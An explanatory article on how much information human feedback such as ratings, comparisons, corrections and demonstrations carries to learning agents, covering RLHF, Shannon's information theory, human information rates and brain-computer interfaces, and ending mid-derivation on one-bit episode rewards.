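# Bandwidth and explicitness of human signals to learning agents

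## What is a human signal, and how is its information measured?

A learning agent is a computer program or robot that chooses actions and uses evidence to revise how it chooses them. For many jobs, nobody can specify in advance what counts as doing well, so people supply evidence as the agent works by rating it, correcting it, showing it how to do the job, or telling it what they want. A human signal is anything a person does that the agent uses as evidence about what the person wants, even if the person did it for some other reason. The bandwidth of a channel is the information its signals carry, measured in bits per signal or bits per second. Bandwidth from the agent to the person matters too, because a person can judge only as much of the agent's work as she can take in.

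Much of the research on these signals belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method companies used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT to answer in ways that people prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the most studied form of RLHF, in which a person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. People can also communicate what they want in many other ways.

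### One wish, sent seven ways

Suppose a household robot has wiped an oak table with an all-purpose spray, but its owner wants it to use wood soap on wooden furniture. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a robot much like this one as its running example. The owner could let the robot know in any of these ways.

| Signal | What the owner does | What the robot still has to guess |
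|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives the job 2 out of 5 | What was wrong with it |
| Choice between two attempts | Watches one run with spray and one with soap, and picks the second | Whether the soap decided it, or the slower wiping |
| Correction | Takes the spray out of the gripper and puts the soap there | Whether the same goes for the chairs |
| Demonstration | Cleans the table herself while the robot records | Which of her movements matter |
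| Instruction | "Use the wood soap on this table" | Why, and what to do with other furniture |
| Description | "Wood needs wood soap" | Which things are wood, and how to apply the soap |
| Unintended cue | Grimaces as the spray comes out | Whether the grimace concerned the robot at all |

An instruction specifies an action, while a description specifies what is good or bad and leaves the choice of action to the agent, so the owner's rule about wood covers furniture she hasn't thought of yet. In a scheme drawn from 141 papers, Metz and colleagues group signals by what the person is trying to do. The owner evaluates when she gives a rating or makes a choice, instructs when she gives a correction, demonstration or instruction, and describes when she states a rule about wood. When she grimaces, she isn't trying to do anything to the robot.

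The soap-or-slower-wiping problem arises in training. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that systems trained on comparisons are prone to credit the wrong cause because each comparison carries so little information. Measuring that information requires a unit and a definition of what the signal is about.

### From signals to goals

In the standard formalism, which Kaufmann and colleagues set out, the agent finds itself at each step in a state $s$ (where the table, the bottles and the gripper are) and takes an action $a$. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule it uses to choose, and gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total over the $H$ steps of a task,

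$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In textbook reinforcement learning the environment hands the agent its rewards. In RLHF the reward function stands for what the person wants, nobody has written it down, and the agent has to estimate it from her signals.

The estimate starts from a prior, the probabilities $P(g)$ that the agent assigns to possible goals $g$ before any signal arrives. When the agent receives a signal $x$, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so $P(g \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid g)\,P(g)$. The factor $P(x \mid g)$ is an assumption about how likely a person who wants $g$ is to send $x$. Researchers usually calculate it with a model of noisy choice. If the assumption is wrong, even a clear signal can move the agent towards the wrong goal.

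### Bits, entropy and capacity

The unit comes from telephone engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and set its meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. For a set of goals with probabilities $p(g)$, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

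$$H(G) = -\sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 p(g).$$

It is zero when one goal is certain. With $n$ goals it is largest, at $\log_2 n$, when they are all equally likely.

Write $H(G \mid X)$ for the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the agent has seen the signal $X$. The drop is the mutual information between goal and signal:

$$I(G;X) = H(G) - H(G \mid X).$$

A signal's information is averaged over every occasion when it could have been given, including those when it wasn't. If an owner hits the emergency stop on one task in a hundred, each stop carries $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, and each task without a stop carries about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per task. That is an upper limit on what the robot can learn about her preferences, since she may have stopped it because the doorbell rang. Kaufmann and colleagues class emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback because they are rare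 and carry little information.

Channel capacity is the most mutual information that a channel can carry per use. If $T$ is the answer the person means to give and $X$ is what the agent receives, then

$$C = \max_{p(t)} I(T;X),$$

with the maximum taken over how often she would give each possible answer. A yes/no channel has a capacity of one bit at best, and whether it delivers that bit depends on the question. "Should I avoid setting fire to the table?" delivers almost nothing, because the robot could have guessed the answer.

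People also make mistakes. Shannon worked through a line that sends 1,000 equally likely zeros and ones per second and gets 1% of them wrong. One might expect 990 bits per second to survive. The true figure is 919, because the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong, and clearing that up would take another 81 bits. In the extreme case half the digits arrive correct by pure chance, and the line carries nothing. The general version of this line, which MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, introduces as the binary symmetric channel, flips each bit with probability $f$. Its capacity is

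$$C = 1 - H(f), \qquad H(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f).$$

At $f = 0.5$ this is zero. At $f = 1$ it is a full bit again, because an agent that knows a person always answers wrongly can reverse each answer to get the right one.

### One goal among 1,024

Suppose the robot is uncertain only about ten household questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether to use soap or spray and whether to move the vase or clean around it. There are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible goals. If they are all equally likely, the entropy is 10 bits, and ten perfect yes/no answers identify the goal. The first answer leaves 512 goals, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one.

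If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, it carries at most $1 - H(0.1) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. Since $10 / 0.53 \approx 18.8$, the robot needs at least 19 answers on average to get close to certainty, and a noisy channel never allows complete certainty. The robot may need more than 19 because the message is only ten bits long and homeowners don't encode their answers to correct errors. Shannon proved that a channel can run near its capacity with arbitrarily few errors, but his proof depends on long messages and clever codes.

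People can repeat themselves, but this takes many more answers. If the robot asks each of the ten questions once, it gets the whole goal right only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 75% but requires 30 answers. Asking five times raises it to 92% but requires 50. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. An owner who has misunderstood the question about the vase will give the same wrong answer all five times, and the robot will become confident in it.

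With a better prior, the robot needs much less information from its owner. Suppose it has worked in other homes and gives the most common of the 1,024 goals a probability of one half, with the other half spread evenly over the rest. The entropy falls from 10 bits to 6, and the minimum number of noisy answers falls from 19 to 12. This holds only if owners do want the most common goal about half the time. An owner who wants a different goal has to supply 11 bits instead of 10, because the new prior gives her goal about half the probability it had when all goals were equally likely.

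This arithmetic counts goals but doesn't measure how bad it is to confuse them. Mistaking wood soap for furniture wax is the same size of error in bits as mistaking it for paint stripper, though the owner would consider the second mistake much worse.

### Later steps cannot add information

Between the owner's signals and the robot's behaviour there are usually several stages of computation. In RLHF a program first fits a reward model, an estimate of the reward function, to the person's answers, and then trains a policy on the reward model. It is tempting to hope that enough computation will draw more about her wishes out of the answers than she put in. The data processing inequality rules this out. If the goal $G$ influences the signal $X$, and some later result $Z$ depends on the goal only through $X$, then

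$$I(G;Z) \le I(G;X).$$

The proof uses Shannon's observation that extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average, so $H(G \mid Z) \ge H(G \mid X,Z)$. Once $X$ is known, $Z$ adds no information about the goal, so the right-hand side equals $H(G \mid X)$. Subtracting both sides from $H(G)$ gives $I(G;Z) \le I(G;X)$.

A thousand thumbs-up or thumbs-down answers hold at most a thousand bits about what the owner wants, however large the model that trains on them. A better learning method wastes less of that information. To learn more than the answers contain, the agent needs another source, such as further questions to the owner, a look around the kitchen, or a better prior to start with.

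### Explicit signals and informative ones

Kaufmann and colleagues call feedback explicit when a person communicates for the purpose of giving feedback, and implicit when the feedback is a side effect of actions with some other purpose. On that definition, ratings, choices and sentences addressed to the robot are explicit, and facial reactions are implicit. The emergency stop is also implicit, because although the owner presses the button deliberately, her purpose is to save the table. The same movements can be explicit or implicit depending on their purpose. Cleaning the table is explicit feedback if she does it to show the robot how, but implicit if she waits until the robot has left and then cleans the table again properly.

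Metz and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit feedback differently. They start from whether the person gives the feedback deliberately, but their formal definition depends on whether software can use the raw signal directly. A slider value therefore counts as explicit. Anything that needs a model to interpret it counts as implicit, including ordinary language, so an owner who tells the robot she was not satisfied has sent an implicit signal. This seems an unhelpful use of the word, since a complaint is plainly meant as a signal. The example does show, though, that a deliberate signal can still take a lot of decoding.

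Neither definition measures how much a signal reveals about the goal. A thumbs-up is explicit under both, but it carries at most one bit and reveals little about what pleased her. A five-point rating carries at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. The second cleaning, which she never meant the robot to see, might reveal which product she uses, how wet the cloth should be and where the vase goes. Kaufmann and colleagues note more generally that explicit feedback is the easiest to learn from, while implicit feedback is often far more plentiful and may convey more detailed preferences. Whether the person intended a signal affects how the agent should interpret it, while mutual information measures how much the agent then learns about the goal.

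### Decisions per signal

When discussing bandwidth, we can define an agent's autonomy as the number of decisions it makes between one human signal and the next. A robot that asks before each wipe has very little autonomy, while one that cleans the house all week after a one-sentence instruction has a lot.

If cleaning the table involves 100 decisions with two options each, there are $2^{100}$ ways to do the job, and an owner who dictated every decision would have to supply up to 100 bits. If the robot can work out the right actions from the goal, she only has to pick the goal, which took 10 bits in the example above. The other 90 bits come from what the robot knows about oak, soap and its own gripper. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because those are facts about the world and not about her wishes. But where the right choice does depend on her wishes, and neither her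 signal nor the prior covers it, the robot is guessing. The more decisions it takes per signal, the more such guesses it can make before she has a chance to object. The question is what each signal must carry, and what the agent must already know, as the number of decisions per signal rises.

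## How fast can a person send information?

A person can only tell an agent things as fast as she can talk, type, point or press buttons. Psychologists began measuring these speeds in bits per second within a few years of Shannon's paper.

### Pointing, typing and talking

Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, asked sixteen college men to tap two metal plates alternately with a stylus, scoring as many hits as they could. He varied the width $W$ of the plates and the distance $A$ between their centres. He treated each tap as picking out one stretch as wide as the plate from a range twice as long as the movement, so that a tap counts as

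$$\log_2 \frac{2A}{W} \text{ bits.}$$

Fitts counted each tap between plates half an inch wide and eight inches apart as $\log_2 32$, or 5 bits. The men took 0.469 seconds per tap, or 10.7 bits per second. When Fitts halved the width, each tap counted as 6 bits and took 0.58 seconds, so the rate hardly changed, at 10.3 bits per second. Other volunteers moved washers between pegs and pins between holes, and Fitts put the best performance across all the tasks at about 10 to 12 bits per second. A stylus sixteen times heavier slowed the tappers only slightly. Fitts concluded that the main limit was the control a movement requires, and that muscle power mattered much less.

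The figure estimates how fast a person could pick out targets of a given size, as when clicking on things on a screen. Nobody received a message in this experiment, because anyone watching knew which plate came next.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of human information rates by two neuroscientists, gives the standard calculation for typing. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, according to an estimate Shannon published in 1951, so the typist sends about 10 bits per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.8 bits and the rate would be 48 bits per second. Typists depend on the predictability of English, and they slow down drastically when copying random characters.

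Speech seems to be faster. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, compared 17 languages and found that speakers of all of them convey about 39 bits per second. The French research agency CNRS explains in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* that this rate is the number of bits per syllable, which ranges from 5 to 8 depending on the language, multiplied by the number of syllables per second. To reach 39 bits per second, speakers need about eight syllables a second if each carries 5 bits, and about five if each carries 8.

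### Why the estimates differ

Each estimate depends on what counts as a different action and how well the receiver could have predicted it. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, got a much lower figure for speech by taking more context into account. They ran a language model over a large collection of recorded English conversations and measured how surprising each word was, given roughly the previous half-minute of talk. The average was 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second. For example, "protein" is rare and therefore surprising out of context, but it is easy to guess at the end of a sentence about eating more fish for health. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.

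The figure of 13 is an average for people chatting, so a speaker with a lot to say might exceed it. The figure also depends on the language model. The true rate is lower if people predict each other's words better than the model does, and it could be higher if their attention wanders.

Fitts had to make a similar choice, and he admitted that setting the range at twice the length of the movement was arbitrary. If he had used the length itself, each tap would have counted as one bit less, and the 10.7 bits per second above would have been 8.5. He also thought that other assumptions, perhaps equally reasonable, would give higher figures.

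These estimates can be set beside others that Zheng and Meister collected:

| Activity | What counts as a different action or answer | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the right key when a lamp flashes | Which lamp it was | 5 |
| Memorising binary digits | Each 0 or 1 | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | Where a piece lands, and which way round | 7 |
| Copy typing | The next character, given the text so far | 10 |
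| Tapping or placing objects | Which target-sized stretch the hand lands in | 10–12 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | Which of about $2^{65}$ arrangements it is in | 12 |
| Conversation | The next word, given the last half-minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | The order of all 52 cards | 18 |
| Reading | The next character, given the text so far | 28–45 |
| Recognising an object at a glance | Which object it is | 30–50 |
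| Speech in 17 languages | The next syllable, with less context | 39 |

### Is it really ten bits per second?

Zheng and Meister conclude that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the rates in their table range from 5 to 50. They say many of the individual estimates are accurate only to within a factor of two.

Zheng and Meister argue against the idea that people think much faster than this but are held back by their hands and mouths. They cite competitors who study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold, and solve it from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the solver spent about 5.5 seconds looking and the rest turning the cube. Taking in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds is 12 bits per second, with very little movement involved. If the fingers were the bottleneck, solvers should spend much less time looking than turning, but they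 tend to split the time about equally. The bottleneck might instead be memorising the cube. Zheng and Meister answer this with the card record, where the competitor has to retain the order for five minutes and still takes it in at 18 bits per second.

The main published criticism is that the figure leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the body uses unconscious signals to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that counting them would give a far higher rate. He and J. A. Pruszynski then published "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second" in *Nature Neuroscience* (2025). *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites their article as an example of the resistance to Zheng and Meister's claim.

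Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the answer, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. The estimate is $14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10$, for 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, recorded ten times a second. This is surely too high, because the calculation assumes every position is equally likely at every moment, when a knee is usually about where it was a tenth of a second ago. Still, it seems right that keeping a body upright takes more than 10 bits per second.

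Zheng and Meister deliberately exclude this kind of control from their definition. They count only differences that matter to the task, so a keystroke lasting 91 milliseconds is the same action as one lasting 92. This is the right way to count what an owner tells a robot on purpose, since she can't express her views through the muscles that keep her balanced. Sauerbrei accepts the argument for conscious tasks and memories, and called it "pretty airtight". A robot might still learn something from watching how the owner moves, and the 10-bit figure puts no limit on signals she doesn't mean to send.

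Paradromics also objects that laboratory tasks are too simple. Someone who only has to say whether a picture shows a cat or a dog can't convey more than one bit per picture, however much else she notices. This is true of two-choice tasks, but it doesn't explain the other rates in the table. A shuffled pack of cards has about $2^{226}$ possible orders, and the record holder still memorized one at only 18 bits per second.

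Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the measurements but points out that they all come from people using their natural bodies. A faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain without showing up in behaviour. Jiang doubts it would be orders of magnitude faster, since brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed, but treats its speed as an open question.

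### Thirty-six kilobytes a day

At 10 bits per second, a person sends 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, in eight hours of nonstop work. For the typist, that is 57,600 words. A plain text file of those words would take up about 288 kilobytes, because computers normally store each character in eight bits, while English text carries only about one bit of information per character. At the speech rate of 39 bits per second, the day's total would be 140 kilobytes, still less than a typical phone photograph.

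This is the most she could tell an agent about her wishes. The real amount is lower, because much of what she types will be greetings, repetition and facts the agent could have looked up. But 36 kilobytes is plenty for many purposes. The ten household questions in the earlier example needed only 10 bits, or one second of typing.

The typist would find it harder to keep up with what the agent writes. If an agent wrote ten times as fast as she does and worked around the clock, it would produce 8.64 million characters a day, thirty times as many as she could type in eight hours. At the reading speeds in the table, she could read between 0.8 and 1.3 million characters in a working day, or 9% to 15% of the total, with no time left to reply. If she had ten such agents, she could read about 1% of their output. She would have to read more slowly if she wanted to find the mistakes.

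### A direct line from the brain

Some people hope to send information faster with a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records activity in the nervous system and turns it into commands or text. Elon Musk has said this is the long-term purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He said in 2018, as quoted by Zheng and Meister, that people have a "bandwidth problem" with computers because their fingers are too slow, and that a high-bandwidth interface would let them live in symbiosis with AI. Jiang notes that Facebook also planned to let people type quickly straight from the brain.

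The argument has some intuitive force because most people feel they have far more going on in their heads than they manage to say. If they are right, and their hands and mouths are what slow them down, a device that bypassed both should let them give an AI system much fuller guidance.

The brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) whose speeds Zheng and Meister report were slower than the hands and mouths they would replace. An implant described in 2021 decoded a paralysed person's attempted handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. A speech implant from 2023 reached 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the method we used for the typist. Jiang wrote in July 2026 that recent systems decode attempted speech at high rates. Some BCIs on sale, such as Brainfingers, are not implants of this kind. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI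 and the Mouse*, a pointing test from 2026, Brainfingers users managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse.

Engineers can presumably keep improving these numbers, but Zheng and Meister argue that even a perfect device would be limited to about 10 bits per second, because its user can't decide what to say any faster. They suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead. They call the feeling of a much richer inner life "the Musk illusion". A person could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if she could do them all at once, but she can only do them one after another.

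Jiang explains that more electrodes let a device record more neural activity, from which a decoder can often extract more information about what a person is doing or is about to do. But much of this information isn't anything the person has decided to say. A word may be active in her brain because it is one of several candidates or because she is reading it silently, and she may prepare a movement and then cancel it. She has to recognise and confirm what was decoded before it counts as her instruction, and that takes her time however many electrodes there are. An agent could use the unconfirmed activity as evidence, but it would then be reading an implicit signal and would have to guess what it means.

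The same objection applies to ordinary feedback. Suppose an owner spends a minute comparing two reports and half a second pressing a key to say which is better. A perfect brain-computer interface would save her only the half second, which is less than 1% of the total. To get more judgements from her, someone would have to make the reports easier to compare.

BCIs can still be useful for steering machines. For a person who can't speak or type, the alternative is a much slower channel or none at all. Jiang also expects real gains from decoders that predict the word a user wants and correct errors, so that she has to make fewer selections. But this prediction doesn't depend on reading the brain. Zheng and Meister point out that most paralysed people can hear and speak, and could tell a robotic exoskeleton to "sip beer" and let it work out the movements.

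## How much does explicit feedback say about the goal?

A person who watches two runs of a robot and presses a button for the better one sends at most one bit, although she could have typed about ten bits per second while watching. Ratings, corrections and demonstrations carry different amounts of information, and a robot that receives several kinds of feedback needs a way to combine them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single rule for interpreting them all. The robot treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of things she could have done, and assumes that she tends to choose the one that best serves her goal.

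### Feedback as a choice

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of options. Each option $c$ stands for some run of behaviour $\xi_c$, and $r(\xi_c)$ is the total reward of that run if $r$ is the person's reward function. Jeon and colleagues assume that she picks $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\xi_c)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\xi_{c'})]\big)}.$$

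The formula uses an expected reward because one option can stand for several runs. For example, "avoid the rug" stands for every route that misses the rug. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and she picks the best option more often as $\beta$ increases.

Say the household robot shows its owner one run with wood soap and one with spray. If she wants soap, the soap run has a reward of 1 and the spray run has a reward of 0. If she wants spray, the rewards are reversed. With $\beta = 3$, she picks the run she prefers with probability $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or 95%. If the robot started at even odds and she picks the soap run, Bayes' rule raises its probability that she wants soap to 95%. To combine this comparison with a later correction, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the two signals under each goal, which is valid as long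 as the signals are independent given her goal.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by supposing that people settle for an option that is good enough, falling short of the best by $\epsilon$ on average. Of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the formula above has the highest entropy, and each $\epsilon$ corresponds to one value of $\beta$. This is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about how someone chooses, but it isn't evidence that people do choose this way.

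The kinds of feedback differ in what the options are and what each option stands for. The table uses a cleaning job with 100 two-way decisions, so the robot could do it in $2^{100}$ ways.

| Signal | Options | What the choice stands for | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs she watched | The run she picked | 1 |
| Thumbs up or down | Up, down | Up: the robot's run. Down: the run she had expected | 1 |
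| Switching off | Press the button, or let the robot continue | Press: the run so far, then standing still. Continue: the rest of the run | 1 |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the arm | The robot's run, bent smoothly to include the push | 6, if the robot can tell 64 pushes apart |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the job | The run she showed | 100 |

The entry for thumbs up or down reflects experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot based on how it did relative to their expectations. People might therefore give a run a thumbs-up in the robot's first week and give the same run a thumbs-down in its tenth. Jeon and colleagues cover only this two-way rating. To extend their account to a five-star scale, one would have to specify which run each number of stars stands for.

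A demonstration doesn't come with a list of options, so the robot assumes that the owner could have chosen any possible run and picked one of the best. This lets it learn a lot from one example, but can mislead it badly if some of those runs weren't available to her. If she demonstrates with spray because the soap has run out, the robot will conclude that she prefers spray.

### Why a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits

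Mutual information is symmetric, so a signal carries as many bits about the goal as the goal would carry about the signal. If the signal $X$ is one of $n$ options, then

$$I(G;X) = H(X) - H(X \mid G) \le H(X) \le \log_2 n.$$

The robot's uncertainty about the goal also limits how much a demonstration can tell it. If the robot is unsure which of four equally likely reward functions is correct, a demonstration can give it at most two bits of information about the goal, even though the demonstrator picked it from $2^{100}$ possible runs.

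The options also have to differ in something the person cares about. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a small grid to a goal square, with a rug in the way. A comparison of two routes that both end at the goal can show whether she minds the robot going over the rug, but not whether she wants it to reach the goal. A demonstration reveals both, because she could have chosen a route that stopped somewhere else.

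### Bits per answer and bits per second

Suppose a cleaning robot doesn't know whether its owner wants it to use soap or spray, or whether she wants it to move the vase or clean around it. Suppose also that the four possible reward functions are equally likely and that she never makes mistakes. The robot could show her two runs that differ only in the cleaning product and ask which she prefers. Her answer gives it one bit, and a second comparison about the vase gives it the other. It could instead show her one run for each of the four combinations and ask for her favourite, which gives it both bits at once.

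Suppose a comparison takes her 5 seconds and a pick from four takes 20, because she has more to watch and remember. The comparisons then deliver 0.2 bits per second and the pick from four delivers 0.1. Two comparisons settle the question in 10 seconds, half the time of one pick from four. Comparisons still deliver twice as many bits per second when she makes mistakes, at least in the choice model above. With $\beta = 3$ and one point of reward for each wish the robot meets, a comparison carries 0.72 bits, and a pick from four carries exactly twice as much but takes four times as long.

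The times are made up, and the result depends on them. If she could pick from four options in less than 10 seconds, the richer question would be the better choice. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same trade-off for robots that work alongside people. Binary ratings are quick and take little effort, but the robot needs more of them.

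Measurements can contradict the arithmetic. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs of behaviours and one for comparing groups. The agents trained on the group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for the pairs, or 61% more for the same human time. The group tool let people express more preferences per minute. A good interface can make a richer question quick to answer, so the common design with two videos and two buttons looks less inevitable.

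### Choosing what to ask

A robot can also get more from each answer by asking better questions. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) built a system that constructs pairs of runs by a simulated self-driving car for a person to compare. It chooses the pair whose answer should rule out the largest volume of possible reward functions. It learned the right reward function faster than versions that didn't choose their questions or couldn't construct new ones.

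In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in this method. Suppose a robot knows only that its owner wants it to reach for a plate at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. To cut the range in half, it might ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This would work if she always chose the speed closer to her ideal, but she can't tell the two apart, so she guesses. Asking about 2 or 8 would also split the range at 5, and most people could answer that easily.

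Bıyık and colleagues proposed that the robot maximise expected information gain. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$, and a reward function with unknown parameters $\omega$, this is

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what she wanted, which is high when she finds the options hard to tell apart. A good question is one that she can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

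The four reward functions above show the difference. Consider three questions the robot could ask an owner who only guesses when two runs are equally good:

- **Soap or spray, with the vase treated the same way in both runs.** Every owner has a clear preference, so the answer carries 1 bit.
- **Soap with the vase moved, or spray with the vase left in place.** An owner who wants soap and an unmoved vase gets one wish from each run, so she guesses. So does an owner who wants spray and a moved vase. Half the possible owners are guessing, and the answer carries only half a bit.
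- **The same run twice.** Everyone guesses, and the answer carries nothing.

The robot expects each answer half the time in all three cases, so volume removal scores the three questions equally. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing identical runs is always one of the best questions by that measure. They think volume removal works in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at a lower-scoring one that happens to be more informative.

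They tested both methods on people, with 15 participants in driving and object-tossing simulations and 12 with a real Fetch robot. In each task, participants answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The studies were small, and the researchers had asked participants to rank the relevant features beforehand so that they would answer consistently. People who haven't thought about what they want would probably give noisier answers.

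The method needs the right model of the person because the robot uses it to predict which questions she will find easy. Letting her say "about equal" raises the most an answer can convey from 1 bit to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, and in simulations it reduced the number of wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's expected information, so the robot stops asking when no question is worth her time.

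### Which kind of feedback to ask for

A robot can use the same calculation to choose between kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues tried this with demonstrations and comparisons in eight 25-by-25 grid worlds, four for training and four for testing. A program stood in for the person and answered ten questions for each of 50 hidden reward functions. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Using both narrowed down the possible reward functions further than demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

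A plausible explanation is that the same run can be best under several reward functions. Once all the remaining candidates predict the same demonstration from the owner, watching her repeat it teaches the robot nothing. The robot can still tell the candidates apart by asking her to compare two runs she would never have chosen herself, such as one that wastes soap and one that leaves streaks.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, deliberately use this order, with demonstrations first and comparisons second. They describe learning from comparisons alone as very inefficient, because the robot must work out a complicated function from binary answers. But demonstrations are often hard to give, especially on a robot arm with many joints. The grid-world experiment counted questions, but not the time or skill each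 would take. Jeon and colleagues point out that the calculation could include such demands.

Another option is to add a question to each comparison. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) asked people which run they preferred and which feature mattered most. In simulations, the robot learned faster than from comparisons alone. The second answer can distinguish a preference for soap from a preference for slower wiping. If there are eight features she might name, it can add up to three bits, and answering takes little extra effort because she has already watched both runs.

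### From backflips to six kinds of feedback

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which could carry at most 900 bits. In other experiments, a program replaced the person and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*). If people make mistakes at that rate, 900 comparisons carry at most 480 bits. This was enough because the comparisons only had to pick out a backflip from the things the robot might do, while the robot learned how its body moved by practising in the simulator.

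Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar situations and actions), and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten simulated tasks, including running, driving and sweeping an object into a hole. For each task, they generated up to 10,000 pieces of feedback of each kind, trained a separate reward model on each kind, and then trained an agent with each reward model.

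When the feedback was error-free, some kinds produced agents as good as an expert on three of the tasks. Both kinds of description generally did best, although demonstrations did better on a swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice, did no better than the alternatives and sometimes worse. When the researchers added errors, the reward models trained on descriptions lost little accuracy, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on one running task but did no better than the average kind on another.

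These results are little help in deciding how to spend a person's time, because a program generated all the feedback from the true reward function or from expert agents. At 5 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person nearly 14 hours, and 10,000 demonstrations would take much longer. The descriptions may also have had an unfair advantage, because the program calculated each one by averaging the true rewards in a group of situations. A person would have to estimate that average, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect from people.

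Real ratings also differ from simulated ones. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated runs of simulated robots, and they often gave different ratings to runs that earned similar rewards in the simulator. The paper treats this as a sign that people care about things the simulator's reward leaves out. That may be right, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations can be told apart only if the same person rates the same run twice.

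Metz and colleagues found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward function was a poor guide to how well the agent performed. On a task with a simulated humanoid, a reward model learned from demonstrations agreed only weakly with the true reward function, yet the agent became nearly as good as the expert. Two reward functions can score many runs differently and still lead to the same behaviour, in which case the agent doesn't need the bits that would distinguish them.

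### One bit per episode

Companies now train language models on tasks that take thousands of steps, often with a single verdict at the end of each attempt. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) turns this into an argument about policy gradient methods, the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. After an episode, the training program adjusts the model by an amount

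$$G = S \times A.$$

The factor $S$ is the direction of change that would make the model more likely to repeat what it just did. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the result was than usual. $S$ can contain billions of numbers, but they depend only on the model and what it did, so they reveal nothing new about the reward function $R$. Everything the update reveals about $R$ comes through $A$. By the data processing inequality,

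$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A \mid \text{history}),$$

and if $A$ can take $B$ values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$.

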